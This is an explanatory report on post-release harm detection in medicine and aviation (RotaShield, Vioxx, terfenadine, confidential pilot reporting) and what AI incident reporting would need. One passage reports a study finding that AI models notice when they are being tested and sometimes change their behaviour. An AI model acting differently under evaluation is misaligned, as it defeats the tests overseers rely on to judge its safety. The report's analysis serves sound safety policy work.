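# How institutions learn from harm after a product is in use, and what general-purpose AI would need

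## What does it take to learn from harm after a product is in use?

Ex post learning means finding a product's faults through harm, or near harm, in real use, and acting on them. It supplements testing before release, such as drug trials on volunteers, flights of prototype aircraft and evaluations of new AI models. A released product reaches far more people than any test included, and some of its faults appear only then. Four established systems deal with these faults: drug safety monitoring, aviation incident reporting and investigation, lawsuits over injuries, and the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. General-purpose AI models, which people can use for many tasks and companies build into many products, have no system as settled. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that organisations still define, monitor and report AI incidents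 inconsistently.

### What testing before release misses

Tests can miss rare harms because they include too few people. If a medicine causes a serious reaction in a fraction *p* of the people who take it, the chance that one patient has no reaction is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of the *n* patients in a trial has one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a trial that found no reactions is the value of *p* that makes this second chance 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, that rate is roughly 3/*n*.

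If a trial of 3,000 patients shows no cases of a particular harm, the true rate may still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 cases among a million users. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is three divided by the number of patients. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for doctors, especially surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against treating zero cases as proof of safety. The true rate may be far lower than the limit, or zero, but the trial cannot show which.

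*Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) covers 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median medicine had been tested in 1,787 people before approval, or 333 if it was for a rare disease. Under the rule of three, a harm that never appeared in groups of that size could still affect up to about 1 in 600 users, or 1 in 110 for the rare-disease medicines. The median fell from about 1,900 people in 2011 to generally under 900 from 2017 on, partly because more new medicines are for rare diseases or narrow groups of patients.

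The rule also assumes that the people in the trial resemble the people who will later use the product, and often they do not. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* points out that trials run under strict conditions in fairly small, selected groups of patients. If a harm affects only people with a condition that 2% of participants have, a trial of 3,000 includes 60 of them, and finding no cases among them rules out only risks above 1 in 20 for that group. If the trial excluded them, its results set no upper limit on their risk.

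Trials also miss harms that develop slowly. In 2012, European regulators approved Picato, a gel for a skin condition caused by sunlight, after trials in 1,165 people. Bouwman and colleagues report that none of them used it for more than three days, so the trials could not have shown the higher rate of skin cancer that led to its withdrawal in 2020.

Unforeseen uses are harder still, because a tester has to imagine a use before testing it. A chair that passes every test for sitting may tip over when someone stands on it to change a light bulb. Sidhu and colleagues write that AI systems fail in ways that assessments before release missed partly because of unanticipated uses, deliberate attacks and behaviour that emerges only in operation. Tests are also a weaker guide when an AI model recognises that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*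 (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that models often remark on being tested and occasionally change their behaviour in response. All six models in the study did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use.

### The learning loop

Learning from a harm takes six steps. Someone has to detect the harm, report it to a body that can compare it with other cases, investigate the cause, correct the product or its use, check that the correction worked, and share the lesson with others who make or use similar products. These steps form the learning loop. They need not happen in order, and a correction may well come before the investigation is over.

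RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in small children, went through the whole loop. About 7,000 infants received it in trials, according to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a history by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Across 27 trials of RotaShield and similar candidates, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 infants on placebo developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one stretch of bowel folds into the next. Chance could easily explain the difference. The manufacturer, Wyeth, listed the condition on the package insert as a possible side effect, and the vaccine got its US licence on 31 August 1998.

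CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* describes each of the 15 cases that doctors and parents had reported to the national system for vaccine side effects by 7 July 1999. The earliest illness began on 21 November 1998. Twelve of the infants fell ill within a week of a dose, but it took months for enough reports to collect in one place. The infants lived in seven states, so a doctor in Kansas with a single patient could not have seen a pattern.

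Fifteen reports made a signal, meaning a pattern in reports that suggests a product may cause a harm and calls for investigation. Three neighbours falling ill after eating at the same café is also a signal, even if they turn out to have caught a virus from each other. To judge a signal, investigators need to compare the number of harms with the exposure, meaning how much the product was used. A junction with ten crashes a year is safer than one with two if ten times as many cars cross the first.

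About 1.5 million doses of RotaShield had been given. Counting one week after each dose gives roughly 29,000 infant-years of observation. Before the vaccine existed, hospitals in New York had seen 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years, so 14 to 16 cases would be expected by chance in the week after a dose. The reporting system had 11 comparable cases, fewer than expected, but CDC knew that doctors and parents report only some of the cases they see, so the real number could be much higher.

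CDC therefore looked for data that did not depend on voluntary reports. Hospital records from Kaiser Permanente, a large health care organisation in California, showed a rate of 314 per 100,000 infant-years in the week after vaccination, compared with 45 among children who had never had the vaccine. In Minnesota, the rate in the week after vaccination was 292. Both rates were based on a few vaccinated infants (three at Kaiser, five in Minnesota), and after adjustment for age the Kaiser data were compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk to a fiftyfold increase.

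CDC responded in July 1999 by advising parents and doctors to postpone vaccination until at least November, though it said the evidence did not establish a cause. The winter rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, so the delay would do little harm. Two larger investigations then found that the risk in the two weeks after a first dose was 20 to 30 times the normal one, which amounted to one or two extra cases for every 10,000 vaccinated infants. At that rate, there would have been about one extra case among the 7,000 infants in the trials. On 22 October the government's vaccine advisers withdrew their recommendation, as CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* explains, and Wyeth took the vaccine off the market the same month.

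Competitors also learned from RotaShield. Merck already had a rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, in mid-stage trials. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the trial Merck then designed around this one rare harm. About 70,000 infants took part, half of them on placebo, and staff contacted their families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose. Throughout the trial, a monitoring board compared the cases in the two groups and could recommend stopping if they crossed limits set in advance. RotaTeq did not cross any of these limits, whereas in simulations a vaccine as risky as RotaShield would have crossed one 85% to 91% of the time. The maker of Rotarix, the other new vaccine, also ran a very large trial. *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* reports that both trials included more than 60,000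 infants.

The review *Childhood Intussusception* reports that studies in several countries still found one or two extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants once the new vaccines were in wide use. That is about a tenth of RotaShield's risk, so the correction had largely worked. Even these trials could not have shown a risk that small, since 35,000 vaccinated infants would yield less than one extra case.

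### Feedback lag and the three kinds of correction

Feedback lag is the time from the first harm to a given correction. One harm can have several lags because it can lead to different kinds of correction. A use restriction, such as a warning label, changes how people may use the product but not the product itself; withdrawal from sale is the extreme case. A repair in use changes units already in service, for example through a software patch or a modified aircraft part. A design change alters how the maker or its competitors design and test later versions. The licensing dates for the newer vaccines in this table come from *Safety study of live, oral human rotavirus vaccine*.

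| Correction after RotaShield | Kind | Date | Lag from first reported illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC advises postponing vaccination | Use restriction | July 1999 | Nearly 8 months |
| Advisers end their recommendation; Wyeth withdraws the vaccine | Use restriction | October 1999 | 11 months |
| RotaTeq, tested for this harm, gets a US licence | Design change | 2006 | More than 7 years |
| Rotarix, tested for this harm, gets a US licence | Design change | 2008 | More than 9 years |

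The table includes no repairs to products in use because nobody can change a vaccine after an infant has swallowed it. A software vendor can repair millions of copies in a week and still write new code with the same kind of flaw. How fast a system learns therefore depends on which correction is being measured.

Splitting a lag into its steps shows which steps took the longest. Most of the eight months before the postponement passed while cases occurred and reports accumulated. The fuller investigation took about three months more. The trial took four of the seven years before RotaTeq's licence. Better reporting could have brought the postponement forward by months, but it would hardly have changed the date of the design change.

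The gap between the two vaccines also did harm. From late 1999 until 2006, American infants had no rotavirus vaccine, in a country where the virus put more than 50,000 children in hospital each year. CDC acknowledged that the balance of risk and benefit might be different in countries where rotavirus killed many more children. Restricting a product's use quickly is plainly good if people can do without it, but otherwise much depends on how soon a better product replaces it.

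### Near misses and safe harbours

RotaShield's loop began with sick children, but a loop can also begin with a near miss, an event that could have caused harm and did not. Someone whose ladder slips but who grabs the gutter in time learns as much about the ladder's feet as someone who falls. Where accidents are rare, near misses may supply most of the available evidence. However, they leave no injuries or wreckage, so others usually hear of one only if a person involved reports it, and that person may be the one who made the mistake.

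A safe harbour is meant to change that decision. It is a promise not to punish or sue a person or company for what they report in good faith. Parents make one when they tell a teenager they won't punish a call for a lift home after drinking. They give up the chance to punish, but they learn something they otherwise wouldn't and the teenager gets home more safely. The drawback is that an injured person may want someone held to account, so the exact scope of the promise matters.

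Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries formally monitor near misses to detect problems, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Definitions of an AI incident in law and public databases differ on whether they include near misses.

### The four systems and the general-purpose model

In drug safety monitoring, or pharmacovigilance, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects once a medicine is on sale. Regulators search these reports for signs that the medicine may be causing harm, and can then change the label, require further studies or end sales.

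In aviation, crews and other staff report incidents and near misses, often with some protection from punishment. Official investigators examine accidents to find causes rather than to assign blame. Regulators can order changes to aircraft already flying, and manufacturers can use the findings in later designs.

Tort law lets an injured person sue a manufacturer for compensation. A case can reveal internal documents and put a price on the harm, which gives the company a reason to change its product even if the court doesn't order it to.

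Vulnerability disclosure starts when someone, often an outside researcher, finds a security flaw in software. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes the details after a fix is released or a deadline passes, so that users can install a patch before attackers learn of the flaw.

Unlike a vaccine or an aircraft, a general-purpose AI model can be built into many different products. The same model may answer questions in a chatbot, mark homework in school software and, as an agent, carry out tasks on a company's computers. When something goes wrong, the evidence may lie with the developer, a cloud provider or the firm that built the app, and Sidhu and colleagues note that none of them can see every sign of harm. Automatic monitoring helps but leaves gaps. In an analysis they cite of cloud services for generative AI, people rather than monitors reported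 38.3% of incidents. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, argue that many risks of these models depend so heavily on context that they may become apparent only after deployment. They propose an AI reporting system like those in health care and transport, with reports from both developers and users.

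## How do drug regulators find harms after approval, and how long does it take?

The 15 reports that raised concern about RotaShield came through a spontaneous reporting system, a type also used for ordinary medicines. These systems rely on people noticing a possible harm and choosing to report it. Gailmard and colleagues propose a similar system for AI, as does *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

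### The path of a report

Suppose a woman in Ohio develops jaundice three weeks after starting a new drug. Her doctor can tell the manufacturer or the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but US law doesn't generally require doctors to do either. She can also report it herself. Consumers sent 53% of the reports in the FDA's database whose source is known, and physicians sent 25%, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026). In Japan, physicians sent 70%.

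Under the US rule, the eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a manufacturer that learns of a case must report it within 15 calendar days if the event is both serious and unexpected. Serious events include death, a stay in hospital, lasting disability and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't mention it, or mentions only something milder or vaguer. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label warns only of raised liver enzymes. The company reports all other events in batches, every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that.

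The report has to record whether the reaction faded when the patient stopped the drug and whether it came back when the patient took the drug again, a comparison that is about as close as a single case gets to an experiment.

Companies must report an event even when they doubt that the drug caused it, and under the rule a report need not be an admission that it did. This removes one reason for a company to keep quiet, but it protects the company less than a safe harbour would, because the patient can still sue. The 15 days start when the company learns of the event, so they leave out the weeks or months in which nobody connected the jaundice with the drug.

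In the European Union, companies have 15 days to report any serious reaction, expected or not, and 90 days to report a non-serious one inside the bloc, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Companies' reporting of side effects*. The reports go to EudraVigilance, a database run by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). In 2025 it received 1,765,581 reports on medicines in use, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). The reports covered about 1.13 million cases, since one case can produce several reports as new details arrive. Almost two thirds of the reports came from outside the European Economic Area.

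EMA passed 658,743 reports on to the World Health Organization (WHO) that year. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden keeps WHO's global database, VigiBase. The monitoring programme behind it dates from 1968, and *VigiBase* (2026), a profile of the database, lists more than 160 contributing countries. By the end of 2025 it held 42.4 million reports. Pooling reports across countries helps regulators find very rare reactions, as pooling across states did with RotaShield, but it also creates duplicates. Panajotovikj and Mestres found about 11 million reports that appear in both VigiBase and the FDA's database, so adding the two together would count many patients twice.

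In August 2025 the FDA began updating its public database of drug reports daily instead of quarterly. On 11 March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single platform to replace seven databases. Together, those databases processed about 6 million reports a year on products ranging from vaccines to animal food. The FDA planned for the platform to cover all the products it regulates by the end of May.

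Companies' reporting duties are much the same since the platform's launch. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that the launch did not alter reporting requirements for medical devices. The 15-day rule for drugs was still in force in July 2026. Outside researchers can now see a cluster of reports sooner, but unreported reactions still don't appear on the platform.

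### Finding a signal in millions of reports

Nobody can read 42 million reports, so regulators first look for reactions that turn up more often with one drug than with others. This is disproportionality analysis. The simplest version, the proportional reporting ratio, needs only four numbers:

| | Reports naming the reaction | Reports naming only other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug under study | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
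| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 49,900 | 50,000 |

The ratio is [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]. Here, 20 of the 1,000 reports on the drug include the reaction, or 2%, compared with 100 of the 50,000 reports on other drugs, or 0.2%. Dividing 2% by 0.2% gives 10, so the reaction's share of reports is ten times as large for this drug as for other drugs.

A few reports can produce a high ratio by chance, so analysts also require a minimum amount of evidence. Panajotovikj and Mestres count a signal only if it has at least five reports and the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval is above 1. In the example, the interval runs from about 6 to 16, and the drug easily qualifies. With 2 reports out of 100 against 10 out of 5,000, the ratio would still be 10, but the drug would not qualify because it would have fewer than five reports.

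The ratio of 10 is calculated from reports, so it doesn't show that the drug makes the reaction ten times as likely, or how many users will have the reaction. The 1,000 in the table is the number of reports, and the table doesn't include the number of people who took the drug. Twenty cases would be 1 in 500 if 10,000 people took it and 1 in 500,000 if 10 million did, but the ratio would still be 10. To calculate an incidence rate, an investigator needs to know the total exposure to the drug and all the cases, including unreported ones.

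The ratio can also change when the risk stays the same. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* lists several ways this happens. One is notoriety, as when a newspaper story about the reaction prompts people to report it. If a story brought in 20 more reports, the ratio in the example would rise from 10 to almost 20. Another is masking. If a different drug became notorious for this reaction and attracted 1,000 reports of it, the share among "all other drugs" would rise to about 2.2%, the ratio would fall to 0.9, and the signal would disappear.

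For these reasons, a high ratio only prompts a closer look at a drug. In 2025 EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals, about two thirds from screening the database and most of the rest from medical journals. They closed 894 and sent 33, fewer than 3%, to the agency's drug safety committee. National agencies sent the committee another 27.

Manufacturers did poorly at finding signals when they searched EudraVigilance for their own products under an EU pilot scheme. From 2018 to 2025, companies sent regulators 61 separate signal notifications, of which 13 were valid and one was eventually confirmed. The EU has ended the pilot and dropped the duty to submit such notifications.

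### Missing reports and missing users

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) estimated the share of side effects that spontaneous reporting misses, using 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked for side effects intensively. The median share missed was 94% overall and 85% for specific serious reactions to specific drugs. In the five hospital studies that looked at more serious reactions separately, it was 95%.

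In the middle half of the studies, 82% to 98% of reactions went unreported. At those rates, 20 reports could represent about 110 to 1,000 cases, so no standard multiplier can convert reports into cases. The estimates are also old. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, published in June 2026, still cites a 2006 estimate that 5% to 10% of reactions are reported, and calls the true extent unknown.

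Under-reporting does not necessarily change the ratio. If doctors report 6% of everything, all four numbers in the table shrink by the same proportion and the ratio stays at 10. But under-reporting does delay detection, because at that rate it takes around 83 cases to produce five reports.

Reports of harm don't show how many people took a drug, and a better form or a bigger database of reports wouldn't change that. The FDA uses Sentinel to find that number. Congress told the agency to build the system in 2007, a pilot began in 2009, and the full system started in 2016. Sentinel draws on insurance claims and health records, which list the people who filled a prescription whether or not they later had a health problem.

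The insurers and hospital groups keep their own data and store copies in a common format. To answer a question, FDA scientists define the drug, the illness and a comparison group, and send every partner the same computer program. Each partner runs it and returns totals. The FDA can then add up how many people took the drug, for how long, and how many became ill, without collecting their medical files in one place.

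Dabigatran, a blood thinner that the FDA approved in October 2010, shows why this is useful. The FDA soon received far more reports of serious bleeding for dabigatran than for warfarin, the older drug it was meant to replace. But doctors already knew that warfarin caused bleeding, so they rarely reported it. When the FDA used the Sentinel pilot to count bleeds among new users of each drug, the rate was no higher with dabigatran. That count barely adjusted for differences between the two groups of patients. A larger FDA study of more than 134,000 older patients, published in 2014, did adjust for them and found that dabigatran caused more bleeding in the gut than warfarin but less in the brain.

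Sentinel also has limitations. It identifies events such as heart attacks from billing codes, which are sometimes wrong, and it misses painkillers bought in a supermarket because they leave no claim. People who get a new drug may also have been sicker to begin with than those who don't. Sentinel works best for testing an existing suspicion, which is one reason the FDA still needs the reports.

### How long it takes

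The standard figures for new US drugs come from *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017). The study followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, with follow-up until February 2017. It counted three kinds of event: withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and FDA safety communications. It found 123 events, which affected 71 drugs, or 32%. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

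Events were about twice as common for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence, and for those approved just before a regulatory deadline. Drugs for psychiatric illness had nearly four times the rate. Hurried approval may let more problems through, but doctors and regulators may also watch such drugs more closely, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

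The interval was shorter for cancer drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 of them, approved from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were ordinary additions to a label's warnings, which Downing and colleagues didn't count. The shorter interval therefore doesn't show that the system became twice as fast.

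Both studies measure time from approval, whereas feedback lag starts at the first harm. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) come closer to measuring that lag in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. They searched for every medicine that a regulator or manufacturer had withdrawn over side effects since 1950, then searched the medical literature for the first report of the reaction responsible. The median gap between that report and the first withdrawal anywhere was six years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years, but for a quarter of them the gap was at least eight.

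First reports of harm came sooner for more recent drugs, but drugs with quicker first reports were not withdrawn any sooner. Reporting may have improved less than it appears, because slow cases among recent drugs are missing from the dataset. A drug launched in 2005, for example, could be included only if it was withdrawn within about nine years. The lack of a link between faster reports and faster withdrawals is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that much of the delay comes from investigating a harm and deciding what to do.

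Onakpoya and colleagues also found that withdrawals often did not spread from one country to others. Of the 462 products, 179 were withdrawn in only one country and 43 were withdrawn worldwide. African countries withdrew fewer products than countries on any other continent, and usually did so later than countries in Europe or North America.

### A slow case and a fast one

In May 1999 the FDA approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx and had designed to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. In March 2000 Merck had the results of VIGOR, a trial in about 8,000 people with arthritis. There were 20 heart attacks among those on rofecoxib and 4 among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The article reporting the trial, published that November, left out three of the 20.

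The VIGOR trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck argued that naproxen was protective. A trial designed to measure heart risk against placebo might have settled the question, but nobody ran one. In April 2002 the FDA and Merck added the VIGOR findings to the label, and doctors kept prescribing the drug.

The answer came from a placebo-controlled trial that Merck was running to see whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients a year on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, more than five years after approval, and thousands of lawsuits followed. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases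 of serious heart disease in the United States.

Spontaneous reports had little chance of exposing this harm. A doctor with 50 patients like those in the colon trial would expect 0.39 of these events a year without rofecoxib and 0.75 with it. One doctor couldn't notice that difference, and a heart attack in a 65-year-old with arthritis has plenty of ordinary explanations. But soon after the withdrawal, Peter Jüni and colleagues published a pooled analysis of the trials in *The Lancet* and concluded that the excess of heart attacks had been clear by the end of 2000. Merck disputed their analysis. If Jüni and colleagues were right, detection took about a year and a half and the rest of the loop took nearly four years.

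The case of the clotting disorder linked to two COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 was very different. The EU authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine, which used a modified adenovirus to carry genetic instructions into cells, on 29 January. By early March, doctors in several countries had seen recently vaccinated people with blood clots in the veins of the brain and, unusually, very few platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. Denmark suspended the vaccine on 11 March, and Germany did the same on 15 March.

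Countries were counting doses, so EMA could compare the cases with exposure almost at once. It calculated that among people under 50, about 1.35 cases of this kind of brain clot would be expected by chance within two weeks of vaccination, but 12 had occurred. The agency announced a warning on 18 March, seven weeks after authorisation, and listed the disorder as a very rare side effect on 7 April. Two days later, research groups in Germany and Norway published a likely mechanism, an antibody that activates platelets. This finding helped doctors diagnose the illness and choose the right treatment. In the United States, health agencies paused Johnson & Johnson's adenovirus vaccine on 13 April after six cases in more than 6.8 million doses.

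Regulators acted within weeks on the vaccine clots, which struck perhaps one person in 100,000, but took years over the harm from rofecoxib, which was far more common. The clots were easier to notice because hardly anyone gets brain clots with low platelets, many of the patients were young and healthy, and they fell ill within days or weeks of an injection with a known date. Rofecoxib made a common illness somewhat more common in older people who took a pill every day. The vaccines were also watched much more closely, and many rich countries had other vaccines to offer, so a pause did them less harm.

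It still had a downside while COVID-19 was killing thousands of people a day, and countries judged it differently. Denmark stopped using the AstraZeneca vaccine. Germany kept it for people over 60, and Britain offered those under 30 an alternative.

Congress had Vioxx in mind when it ordered the system that became Sentinel. Large sets of patient records, like those Sentinel uses, are well suited to detecting a common harm that no single doctor could notice. Graham's study used the records of 1.4 million Kaiser Permanente patients in California. It found that patients taking high doses of rofecoxib (Vioxx) had about three and a half times the risk of serious heart disease of those taking celecoxib, a similar drug.

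### Why most corrections restrict use

Most of these corrections changed who took the product or what doctors knew about it, which is the usual result. Of the 123 events Downing and colleagues counted, 120 were warnings or communications and three were withdrawals, so all of them were use restrictions. EMA's committee assessed 60 signals in 2025, and 26 had led to changes in the product information by the end of the year. One signal, about older people hospitalised after a chikungunya vaccine, led to a full review of the product. Citeline, a trade publisher, reported that just over half of 453 recommendations from the committee's first six years were for label changes.

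A drug's benefits and harms come from the same molecule, and changing even a few atoms makes a different drug, which needs its own trials. Manufacturers can sometimes change the dose or the coating instead, but this works only when the harm depends on how the drug is delivered. Onakpoya and colleagues mention withdrawn drugs that came back in safer formulations.

To prevent harm, a new label also has to change what people do. A doctor who learned to prescribe a drug ten years ago may never read the new label, and a patient with two doctors may get two drugs that should never be taken together. One such combination led to the clearest case of safety monitoring changing how companies design drugs.

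### The exception: screening for heart-rhythm risk

The hay fever drug terfenadine, sold in the United States as Seldane from 1985, was popular because it didn't make people drowsy. In 1990 doctors described a 39-year-old woman who had fainted repeatedly while taking it with ketoconazole, a drug for fungal infections. Her heart had gone into torsades de pointes, a fast, irregular rhythm that can kill within minutes.

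Researchers worked out why over the next few years. The liver normally turns almost all terfenadine into fexofenadine before it reaches the rest of the body. Ketoconazole blocks the enzyme that does this, so terfenadine builds up in the blood. It then blocks hERG, a channel through which potassium leaves heart cells after each beat. The cells take longer to reset, and an extra beat at the wrong moment can set off the dangerous rhythm. An electrocardiogram shows the delay as a longer QT interval, the time from the start of the heart's main electrical signal to the end of its recovery.

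| Correction after terfenadine | Kind | Year | Lag from the 1990 case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed warning against risky combinations | Use restriction | 1992 | 2 years |
| FDA approves fexofenadine as a replacement | Design change | 1996 | 6 years |
| Terfenadine leaves the US market | Use restriction | 1998 | 8 years |
| International guidelines S7B and E14 make heart-rhythm testing routine for new drugs | Design change | 2005 | 15 years |

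The liver converts terfenadine into fexofenadine, which relieves hay fever about as well and has little effect on the heart potassium channel that terfenadine blocks. Terfenadine's makers were lucky to have this safer alternative.

The same heart rhythm disturbance kept appearing with otherwise unrelated drugs. Manufacturers withdrew or sharply restricted astemizole, another hay fever drug, in 1999 and cisapride, a heartburn drug, in 2000. Many of these drugs blocked the same channel. European regulators issued advice on testing for this effect in 1997, and some companies had begun screening for it before the international guidelines came out.

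The guidelines came from the International Council for Harmonisation, in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. Under S7B, companies test whether a compound blocks the hERG channel in cells and whether it lengthens the QT interval in animals. Under E14, they test the drug in people, typically in a dedicated study of healthy volunteers. The volunteers also take a placebo and a drug known to lengthen the interval slightly, to confirm that the study could have detected an effect. The new drug passes if the results rule out an average lengthening of 10 milliseconds, on an interval of roughly 400. Regulators can still approve a drug that fails, but it will need closer heart monitoring in later trials and probably a warning.

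This works because the test detects a marker of the harm instead of the harm itself. If a drug killed one user in 50,000 through torsades, then by the rule of three a trial would need about 150,000 people to have a good chance of seeing even one death. But most people who take enough of such a drug show a lengthened QT interval, so a few dozen volunteers may be enough. A laboratory can test for a blocked channel before anyone takes the drug, when a chemist can still alter the molecule cheaply. The makers of the later rotavirus vaccines had no such marker for intussusception, so their trials had to be very large.

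The screening seems to have achieved its main aim, since sudden withdrawals of new drugs for this reason, which recurred in the 1990s, have all but stopped. It is harder to say how many useful drugs have been lost because of the screening, since nobody counts them. Verapamil, an old heart drug, blocks the hERG channel but rarely causes torsades, because it also blocks a calcium channel, which partly cancels the effect. A company that found a similar compound today might well drop it after the first laboratory result. From 2013 the FDA and other researchers developed tests that measure effects on several channels together, and in 2022 regulators revised the guidance so that laboratory results can, for some drugs, help to replace the dedicated human study.

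## How does aviation turn accidents and near misses into safer aircraft?

Aviation regulators can order airlines to repair an aircraft before it flies again, whereas drug regulators can rarely do more than restrict a medicine. Aviation regulators also learn of many faults before anyone dies, because pilots report their own mistakes and aircraft record what happens on each flight.

In the United States, separate agencies collect this information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft and airlines, runs air traffic control and can suspend a pilot's licence. Pilots are reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency with that power, so the space agency NASA takes their confidential reports. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigates accidents because the FAA may have contributed to them.

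| Channel | Who runs it | What it collects | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports | NASA | Accounts from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others | Nothing |
| Airline programmes | Airlines, with unions and the FAA | Staff reports and recorded flight data | Changes within the airline |
| Accident investigation | NTSB | Wreckage, recordings and interviews | Evidence, but no safety changes |
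| Airworthiness directives | FAA | Evidence of faults from makers, airlines and investigators | Inspections, repairs and limits on flying |

### The bargain behind confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

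The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which some proposals for AI incident reporting take as a model, opened in April 1976 to fill this gap. Anyone involved in aviation can send it a report. NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026) includes one from a member of a search-and-rescue team who had demonstrated a drone at a conference in October 2025. Back home, the pilot reread the team's flight authorisation and found that it covered only their own county. The FAA might never have heard of the flight without this report.

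The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) bars the agency from using such a pilot's report, or anything derived from it, to take action against the pilot. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their certificate. To qualify, the pilot must have reported within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

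The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or events that show a pilot is unqualified. If someone reports a crime or an accident, NASA forwards the report to the authorities with the person's name on it. The waiver also binds only the FAA, so it does not stop an injured person from suing.

NASA protects reporters mainly by keeping no record of who they are. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts read the report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter to clear up a detail. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, sends it back and keeps no copy. If the FAA later opens a case, the pilot can use the strip to prove they reported in time. Analysts remove other identifying details, merge reports of the same event and add selected cases to a public database. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, staff then destroy the original reports.

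When a report describes a hazard that needs attention, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. In 2023 it passed on a warning about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway, although NASA had no power to require the changes.

ASRS seems to have done more to change how people operate aircraft than how manufacturers design them. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Of the 1,556 alerts from 2014 to 2023, only 357 were about aircraft systems, avionics or engines. Most of the others concerned airports, air traffic control, navigation and hazards to flight. The changes NASA is proudest of also concern how crews work. It credits the reports with helping to develop crew resource management, which trains crews to share information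 and question each other, and with contributing to a 1981 rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit at critical stages of flight.

The immunity has always been contentious. When the head of the FAA wanted to cut it back in 1979, pilots' groups told Congress that doing so would harm safety. Even with today's limits on immunity, the system received 8,846 reports in February 2026, up from about 400 a month at the start. More than half of the February reports came from airline and air taxi pilots.

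### Recorded flights and European deadlines

Many airlines run a similar scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program. A committee of airline, union and FAA representatives reviews each report and decides on corrections. The airline can't discipline a pilot on the basis of an accepted report, but the committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, crime, alcohol or deliberate falsification.

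Airlines also analyse data from flight recorders, which don't depend on anyone noticing a problem or admitting to it. If crews keep approaching one runway too fast, the airline can find the pattern even if each crew thought its own landing was normal. A national programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, pools this data with staff reports and radar tracks. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports that the programme holds digital data from more than 32 million flights and radar data from more than 120 million. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, removes the airlines' identities from the data so that airlines can compare themselves with competitors.

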